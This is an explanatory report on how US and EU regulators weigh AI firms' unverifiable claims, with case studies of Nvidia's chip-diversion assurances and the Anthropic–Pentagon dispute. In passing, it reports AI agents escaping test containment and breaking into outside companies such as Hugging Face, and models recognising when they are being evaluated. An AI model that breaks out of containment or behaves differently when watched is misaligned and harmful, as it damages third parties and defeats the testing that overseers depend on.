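# How regulators should weigh technical claims from AI firms that they cannot verify

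## What AI firms tell regulators and why officials often cannot check it

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide on technical facts that only the regulated company can see. A licensing officer must decide whether a shipment of AI chips may leave the country, which depends on who will really use the chips. An enforcement lawyer must decide whether a company broke a safety law when one of its models escaped from a test, which depends on logs stored on the company's own servers. In both cases, the company holds the evidence and benefits if the official believes its account. The official can't simply wait until the facts are clear, because a late decision can also do harm.

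A claim is unverifiable to an official who lacks the access, skill or time to check it before making a decision. Someone else might be able to check it. The claim may be true or false, and companies make many true statements that no official could confirm.

### Who decides what

Most of the claims come from chip makers and frontier developers. Chip makers, of which Nvidia is the best known, design the processors that AI models run on. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models.

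In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips and polices what happens to them afterwards. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists about 30,500 license applications in the calendar year, at 62 days each on average, and 1,840 end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that a product's location and use match what the exporter said. In January 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the agency stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for some advanced chips and began to judge applications case by case, provided that exporters meet criteria on security, testing and production. The agency therefore relies more on what exporters say, because an officer who presumes refusal has less need to know whether an application is accurate.

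In the United States, state attorneys general can investigate and sue companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. Both are allegations in a case that has barely begun.

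The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computer systems by themselves) had broken into outside organizations. According to press coverage summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the office was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal probes could follow within the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, a point that Constantin (2026) raised in October in *‘AI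 must remain under human direction’*.

Government testing institutes evaluate models but do not license them. The American one, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The AI Security Institute is its British counterpart. A presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order gives no official the power to block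 a release. The last group of decision-makers is the agencies that buy AI models for their own use, which can at least refuse to sign a contract.

AI firms make three kinds of claim to these officials. The first concerns where products go, especially whether there has been diversion, which means that a controlled product has reached a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. Nvidia's assurances about its chips are of this kind. The second concerns what a model can do. The third concerns how safe a model is or how well contained, where containment means the measures that should keep a model under test from acting on outside systems. Each kind has to be checked differently. An inspector can count chips, but a tester can observe a capability only after finding the right way to bring it out. A firm that claims containment is claiming that the model did not act on outside systems, so evidence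 in a single overlooked log file can disprove the claim.

### Five reasons a claim cannot be checked

The most obvious obstacle is lack of access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the two companies will not let Britain's AI Security Institute, which was set up to test models, test their new ones. Invited outsiders get only somewhat more access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two research organizations reviewed the incident without all the relevant files, the law scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). The law can solve this problem by compelling access, but money mostly cannot, because the company decides whom to let in.

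In other cases, officials have the documents but lack the skill to judge them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS has asked for 38 specialized engineers for that fiscal year to make licensing determinations and testify in criminal cases. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). More funding fixes this problem, but slowly. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS went from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that more than half of the new money over that period came in just two years.

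Even people who have both access and skill run out of time. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they share a connection with other testers that cuts them off at a usage cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that its average enforcement agent carries 26 cases and another 19 leads. These figures come from a request for more money, so they are self-interested too, though Congress could check them against the case files. Both cures work here, since a law can lengthen the testing window and a budget can pay for more people to work within it.

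The lack of any accepted measurement is harder to fix. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes many properties of frontier models as difficult to verify "even by their own developers". Evaluators usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, but these become less informative over time. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies may simply be training on the test. Models have also begun to detect when they are being tested, so testers cannot be sure how they behave otherwise. Official measures exist, but outsiders cannot examine the most important American one. The White House finished a testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce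 key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A legislature can name an official test, but it cannot ensure that the test measures the right thing. Money can improve measurement only by funding research, and nobody can predict whether or when that research will succeed. Alder (2026) reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark in October, made with CAISSI to help agencies judge model risk. Such work can be expensive. A testing firm asked to build a harder hacking benchmark told Axios that it would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

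Finally, some claims are about the future, such as an exporter's promise that its chips will still be in the same data center in two years. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, its staff made only 54 before shipment, and even those could show only that the buyer looked reliable at the time. More legal power or funding would not let officials verify such a claim on the day they decide. It could, however, let them make the promise binding, with a penalty for breaking it, and send an inspector later.

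An agency that misidentifies the obstacle wastes its effort. For example, if it hires engineers when it lacks access, they will have nothing to examine. An agency can also face several obstacles at once. Taylor (2026), a founder of the American testing center, recalled in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that his team needed to work inside the frontier companies but had neither the funding nor the access. He now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, so he stands to gain from a market for verification, but he is easier to believe on this point because he is admitting a failure of his own project.

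### Four ways a statement can mislead

A false statement to a regulator may be a lie, a careless statement or an honest error. A liar knows that the statement is false. BIS's recent cases include a man convicted of submitting false export documents for a stolen-car ring, and submitting false documents for AI servers would be the same offense. A careless speaker does not know whether the statement is true and has not taken the trouble to find out. Someone who makes an honest error took reasonable care but was still wrong.

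Carelessness can be hard to tell from honest error. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor made a mistake in connecting a test environment (Fortune, 2026). If an Anthropic employee had told a regulator during those months that the company's tests were contained, the statement would have been false but not necessarily a lie. Whether it was careless would depend on how soon a diligent company would have read its logs.

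Developers are especially prone to honest mistakes about what their models can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argued that current tests were extremely likely to miss some threats or underestimate a model's abilities. A developer may therefore test in good faith, report that its model cannot help to build a weapon, and be wrong. The argument is two years old, but if anything it is stronger now that some models can recognize when they are being tested.

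A true statement can also mislead, usually through what it omits. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that frontier developers consistently publish their models' scores on capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Every published score may be correct. Regulators also choose which comparisons to present. BIS told Congress that its average of 62 days per license was well under the 90-day legal benchmark and close to the 60 days of 2024. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compared the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 and called the increase stark. Neither comparison is false, but a reader who saw only one would misunderstand the trend.

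A firm may misleadingly tell a regulator "Our tests were contained" because it is lying, because an engineer misread a log, because the test was inadequate, or because it left out important facts. The sentence reads the same in each case, so an official who has nothing else to go on cannot tell whether the right remedy is punishment, a duty to investigate before speaking, a better test, or a rule against leaving things out.

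### Models that stay inside the company

Officials have the most trouble checking claims about models that a company uses but does not sell. Developers keep some of their strongest models in-house for months. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that was much better at mathematics. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system does real work, such as writing code or helping to train its successor, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version.

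Officials can learn about a model on the market even if its maker doesn't cooperate, because users complain, researchers probe it, and rivals and journalists look for faults. None of this happens with a model used only inside the company, so officials know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper add that a regulator must show that a system falls under the law before it can demand information about it. To show this, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into training, what the system can do, and what staff use it for, which is information it cannot yet demand.

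They compared four sets of rules as these stood in January 2026. Three were law, and the fourth was a bill in Congress.

| Rules | What the developer must provide on internal models | What officials still lack |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports, which fall due only when a model goes on the market |
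| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries; a register of the developers covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | The test data; a list of each developer's internal systems |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Knowledge of whom to ask; a means of enforcement while a model stays in-house |

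Even an accurate summary goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then changes daily through February, adding training, tools and connections to other systems. By March the system may be able to do things that the assessment never covered. If the company classed each change as minor, under criteria it wrote itself, it would not have had to disclose any of them. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that developers have real trade secrets to protect, but point out that other industries protect theirs while still allowing oversight. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

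Their analysis is based on legal texts and has no data on what companies leave out. The events of the following summer mostly support it. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz wrote of the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's research models that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. "Discovered" is a slight overstatement, because according to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing. Outsiders can therefore sometimes detect what an internal model does, but in this case the first outsider to detect it was the company under attack.

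### Believing too much and believing too little

An official who cannot check a firm's claim may trust it too much or too little. Too much trust can mean licensing chips that end up with a forbidden buyer, or accepting an assurance that a model is contained shortly before it gets into somebody else's servers. The harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, and it may stay hidden for months. An official who trusts too little may refuse or delay a sound request. Exporters then lose sales. With AI models, the harm may fall on defenders. The June order is meant to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which would go without them if an agency wrongly distrusted a developer's account. This harm shows sooner because a company that is losing business has good reason to complain.

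Critics accuse BIS of both errors at once. Warren's letter cites reports that American companies lost business while their applications piled up, and that loopholes in the rules may be letting advanced chips reach China. She is a political opponent of the administration and relies heavily on press accounts, but she is not the only source for the backlog. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, described staff turnover of nearly 20%, reviews lasting months and billions of dollars in delayed exports. BIS maintains that it processed licenses quickly despite a 43-day government shutdown.

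Both complaints can be true, because a slow review is not necessarily a careful one. If an application sits for three months and nobody learns anything new about the buyer, the exporter has been held up as if its claims were disbelieved, but the risk that the chips will be diverted has not fallen.

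## Chip diversion: Nvidia's assurances and US export decisions

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a reporter that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Between those dates the US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two senators asked whether Huang's assurances had influenced the licensing. There is now good evidence that the assurances were wrong, but much weaker evidence that they changed a decision.

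### What Huang said in May 2025

Speaking to Bloomberg News in Taipei, Huang gave two reasons for his confidence (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). The first was that Nvidia's newest product, the Grace Blackwell system, is too big for anyone to carry off in a backpack. It can hold 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and weighs nearly two tons. The second was that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and wanted to keep buying, and therefore "monitor themselves very carefully".

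The point about size is true of Grace Blackwell, but Nvidia also sells restricted chips in much smaller units, and smugglers can ship even a two-ton machine as freight under false papers. The point about customers is somewhat persuasive for a large company that needs the next shipment, but not for a front company that plans to buy once and disappear.

Huang's two reasons explain why diversion would be difficult or unwise, but he did not say in the published interview that Nvidia had searched for it. "There is no evidence" can mean that someone looked hard and found nothing or that nobody looked, and an official would give the first much more weight.

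Some evidence was already public. The Bloomberg story itself mentioned a Singaporean probe into shipments of Nvidia chips. In a letter of March 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's GPU imports in a year and a Wall Street Journal report of Chinese engineers arriving in Malaysia with hard drives (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

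The Singaporean probe is the strongest of these three items, because a government had found enough to start investigating. A boom in data centers could also explain the surge in Malaysian imports, and engineers who carry hard drives to Malaysia are probably bringing data to the chips, not taking chips to China. Huang could have defended saying that nobody had proved diversion, but saying there was "no evidence" of it was already too strong.

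Officials also had information that the public did not. The Commerce Department had been investigating one of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed, since 2024, and it asked Nvidia for sales records in the same month as the Taipei interview. The published timeline doesn't give the day of the request, so Nvidia may have received it after Huang spoke.

### The smuggling cases

Huang repeated the claim in the autumn of 2025. In a letter to Nvidia dated June 1, 2026, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cited a Bloomberg video from November 20, 2025, whose title quotes Huang as saying there was no diversion of chips overseas. On the day of the video, the Justice Department announced the arrest of US citizens and Chinese nationals over Nvidia GPUs sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

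Two larger cases followed. On December 8, 2025, the department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export $160 million of Nvidia's restricted H100 and H200 chips. On March 19, 2026, it announced charges against a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and two other people linked to the company. Prosecutors allege that the three used shell companies and overseas fronts to hide the servers' real recipients.

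Press and official accounts differ widely on the size of the Super Micro case. Both of Warren's letters put the value of the servers that the defendants conspired to send to China at about $510 million. Tom's Hardware gave $2.5 billion, and Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) referred to "billions of dollars worth" of servers. Neither the senators nor the two outlets explained the gap. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure covers all the servers sold through the alleged scheme, and the smaller one only those that prosecutors can trace to China. Officials who cite the case should say which figure they mean, since one is about five times the other.

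If the charges are true, diversion happened on a large scale, but they don't establish what Nvidia knew. A scheme built on shell companies is meant to deceive suppliers, and it may have deceived Nvidia. The charges are stronger evidence against Huang's argument that customers monitor themselves, because the accused include a customer's founder, who would ordinarily help do the monitoring. Warren added that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after the indictment. A company can keep a partner whose employees are accused, but Nvidia would then need another way of knowing where the partner's servers go.

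### The decision to sell H200 chips to China

On December 3, 2025, Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Technology companies were lobbying at the time for permission to sell some advanced chips to China. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there.

The timing was awkward because the Justice Department had announced its $160 million case only hours earlier, as seven Democratic senators pointed out in a letter of December 12 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The department had described the smuggling of these same chips as a threat to national security.

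In a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both senior Democrats, described how Nvidia's chip sales to China work. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan and ships them to the United States for a security review. The government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, the Commerce Department grants an export license, and Nvidia sends the chips to China. Wyden and Neal call the tariff an unconstitutional export tax.

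AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released, and they count approvals rather than deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

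### The senators' question and Nvidia's answer

Four days after the Justice Department announced the Super Micro charges, Banks and Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They argued that Huang's remarks had contradicted reporting available at the time and had "potentially misled U.S. officials". They asked Commerce to pause and review all licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to Southeast Asian intermediaries, and to require in-person checks before renewing them. They also asked that future licenses for the intermediaries carry binding commitments that an outsider can audit, and that a proven breach cancel the license automatically. Finally, they asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made materially false or misleading statements to officials or the public, and whether those statements had influenced licensing.

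Huang had made the remarks to reporters, and the rules on misrepresentation mainly cover what a company tells the agency. The senators therefore had to explain why the remarks should matter to a licensing officer. They reasoned that if Nvidia could not detect smuggling through Southeast Asia, it was unlikely to be able to control who used the chips it shipped directly to China. On this view, officials can use an assurance about Malaysia to help judge Nvidia's competence in China. The inference is reasonable, although a known buyer in China is easier to watch than a chain of resellers.

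Nvidia replied that strict export compliance was a top priority, according to *Senators Seek Probe of Huang’s 2-Ton AI Chip Remarks*, an article on the minor finance site Rallies. That may well be true, but the reply does not address whether Huang's statement was accurate or what he had based it on.

In her June letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee, Warren asked what records or data the committee had received to support the "no evidence" claims. This is the most useful question in the correspondence, because the answer would show whether Nvidia had looked for evidence before saying there was none. A week later Huang declined an invitation to testify in public, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

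### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that runs data centers with Nvidia chips. Newspapers had raised doubts about it by October 2025, but the US government did not give its own account until November 17, 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement.

By that account, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers also carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

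The joint statement does not mention August 2025, when, according to a Commerce official who spoke to Reuters, Nvidia contacted the investigators directly and asked to meet one of them. Nvidia told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had said it could communicate with them (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Nvidia replied that, as an American company, it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

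News reports give two explanations for why Commerce stopped its Megaspeed inquiry. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarized a New York Times story according to which Commerce halted the inquiry and passed it to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel had approached the investigators. Commerce officials responded that the senior official concerned had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce paused the inquiry because the Justice Department had asked it to.

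Both accounts of the pause could be true, since the Justice Department might have made its request after Nvidia's approach. If prosecutors wanted the case for themselves, the pause made things more serious for Megaspeed, but if Nvidia's approach caused it, a supplier had slowed an inquiry into its own sales. The joint statement does not settle the matter, because it gives no date for the handover. It is also not neutral, since the two departments issued it during a scandal about their own conduct and used it to praise Lutnick's "excellent work".

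Nvidia's motive for the approach is also in doubt. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter said one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang wanted him to contact the government as a favor to Alice Huang. According to the summary, Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with her, and US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Teter also believed Jensen Huang had withheld information from him. The summary is the Republican majority's selection from a long interview. If it is accurate, however, officials may have heard from a lawyer who did not know all the relevant facts about his company's customer.

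Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The joint statement announced no charges against anyone in the case.

Nvidia's defense is that the government never warned it. A spokesperson said that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign buyers, and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, observed that this defense shifts the pressure to Lutnick. Investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and if they did not share their suspicions, Nvidia kept selling to a customer that the government knew more about than Nvidia did. The defense is weaker from May 2025, when Nvidia learned from the request for records that investigators were at least interested in Megaspeed.

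### A rule that relies less on assurances

Two days after the joint statement, BIS tightened its rules. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that an interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if a data center could use them to provide substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also caps the computing power a data center may provide to these companies without further approval. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there.

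The main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they are barred from buying. The chips can stay where the exporter said they would be, so remote renting is not diversion in the ordinary sense. An exporter could therefore tell the truth about a chip's location and still leave an official with a false idea of who was using it.

The new rule also requires the exporter to persuade BIS that a sale is safe. BIS now treats five countries as risky whatever an individual buyer promises, whereas Huang had argued in 2025 that buyers abroad would monitor themselves. Officials will still depend on what the exporter tells them in the application, but they no longer need to find evidence of diversion before rejecting it.

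### Huang's testimony

On December 1, 2026, Huang gave House investigators a closed interview that lasted more than 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

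Huang remembered little else. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists among the gaps how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. The chief executive of a very large company might honestly not know such things, but if so, he was badly placed to assure anyone in 2025 that no chips had been diverted.

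Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quoted him as saying that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". When Warren pressed him on his earlier denials, Huang answered, "It was not a lie", and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. This reply defended only his belief about one customer, although in 2025 he had denied that there was evidence of any diversion.

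PBS News' *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026), by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, found that several of Huang's answers appeared to contradict his earlier remarks. The table shows how his statements on chip diversion changed. Its last column draws on the hearing and on *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the text he submitted to the senators.

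| Subject | Earlier statement | Senate, December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China | There is no evidence of any (May 2025) | He believes that smuggling is happening |
| How to prevent it | Customers monitor themselves (May 2025) | No company can stop smuggling alone |
| Megaspeed | To the best of his knowledge, it did not divert chips (December 1, 2026) | He did not believe that it was diverting chips; Nvidia will keep investigating |
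| Why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed | He did not know or could not recall (December 1, 2026) | Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see some of its boxes |

The last row matters most for judging honesty. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Five months later Huang was again denying diversion. A customer that hides boxes has not necessarily sent chips to China, and Huang may not have known in November what his inspectors had seen in the spring. But Nvidia had seen enough to give up a major customer, and someone who heard only the denial would not have known that.

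The admission of December 2026 is easier to believe than the denial of 2025 because it went against Nvidia's interests. The harm to Nvidia was limited, however, because the Justice Department had by then charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and a further denial would have been hard to sustain. Huang also continued to deny that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Nobody outside the company can check that claim without internal records, because it concerns what Nvidia believed. He offered some remedies that outsiders can check more easily, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to help locate chips.

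### Did the assurances change any decision?

Huang's assurances could have changed a decision only if the officials responsible heard them, believed them, and were prepared to decide differently without them. Whether all three conditions were met varies from one decision to another.

The earliest decision that Nvidia's assurances could have influenced was the cancellation of the AI diffusion rules, with which the Biden administration had tried to stop chips sold to other countries from being diverted to China. A claim that diversion does not happen would be an obvious argument against such rules. But Droulers's article reports that Trump had already decided to cancel them when Huang spoke in Taipei, so that remark came too late to affect the decision, though Nvidia may have said similar things to officials in private beforehand.

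The H200 decision came after the remark, but the remark is unlikely to have caused it. The government announced a smuggling case involving the H200 on the day of the decision, and Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for a year or more, so at least some officials knew that "no evidence" was wrong. Their knowledge may never have reached the White House, but the December case was public. An absence of smuggling through Malaysia would also be a weak argument for letting Chinese companies buy the chips openly, which is what Trump was deciding.

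Officials had other possible motives. The government takes 25% of the value of each sale. Critics also point to lobbying and gifts. Wyden and Neal write that, before the decision, Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million toward Trump's personal priorities, such as a new White House ballroom. The seven senators cite press reports of a "charm offensive". These are accusations by political opponents, and the timing of the gifts does not prove that they caused the decision. Huang and the administration did have a close relationship. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report Huang's testimony that Trump called him twice during Huang's brief absence from his post in 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

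Huang may well have influenced the H200 decision. The seven senators cite, among other press reports, a July 2025 New York Times article on how he had persuaded Trump to allow chip sales to China. But he could also make arguments that didn't depend on Nvidia's assurances about diversion, such as that the world's AI should run on American technology. That is a policy opinion, which an official can weigh without trusting Nvidia on any fact.

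BIS is most likely to have relied on Nvidia's word in granting the individual licenses that followed, since it now judges them case by case. Wyden and Neal cite a New York Times report that Commerce approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If the report is right, the officers presumably accepted the paperwork's description of these buyers, because a visit would have shown that the companies weren't there. Or the officers may have been lax and approved the sales without giving the paperwork much thought.

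Nvidia's assurance about China's military may have mattered here. At the December hearing, Warren asked whether Nvidia's license applications had accurately described the risk that the Chinese military would get American chips. Huang defended the applications and said Nvidia had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he had also said publicly that he was certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons. Unlike the remark about two-ton machines, Nvidia's argument was made to the agency in writing, and it addressed a point that a licensing officer has to consider. It was also a prediction about a foreign military, which Nvidia is in no special position to make. An officer could have asked US intelligence agencies instead.

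The effect of an assurance is hardest to trace when officials do nothing, because they rarely record their reasons for not writing a rule. Eighteen months passed between Huang's remark and the new rule on data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. Meeks has asked why the administration did not adopt rules against chip smuggling sooner. Huang's confidence might have contributed to the delay, but so might a shortage of staff, the trade talks with China or disagreement with the policy.

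Even Nvidia's critics are careful on this point. In her opening statement on December 3, published in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Warren said that Huang had lied to the public and to investors, but only that he had "perhaps lied" to government regulators. Banks and Warren had asked Commerce in March to find out whether the statements influenced licensing, which suggests that they did not know either.

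Commerce's files could settle much of this. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, has ordered the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Lutnick is due before the committee on December 17. The license applications, with the reviewing officers' notes, would be the most useful records because they would show what Nvidia told the agency and whether anyone there relied on it.

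## Capabilities and vendor control: Anthropic's disputes with the US government

In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on the basis of a technical claim that the company disputed. In March the Pentagon barred Claude from its systems, partly because a senior official believed that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models because it believed that someone had found a way around their safeguards. No neutral body had settled either claim when the government acted.

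### From contract dispute to security risk

The fullest account of the Pentagon case is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Anthropic's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use.

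On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

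### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memo of March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box with possible backdoors. In a court declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do something like this. Neither the memo nor the rest of the Pentagon's file explained how Anthropic could do it.

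Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who described what happens after the company delivers a model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work, and the Pentagon then decides whether to use it. Once the model is running, it doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot interfere with the model.

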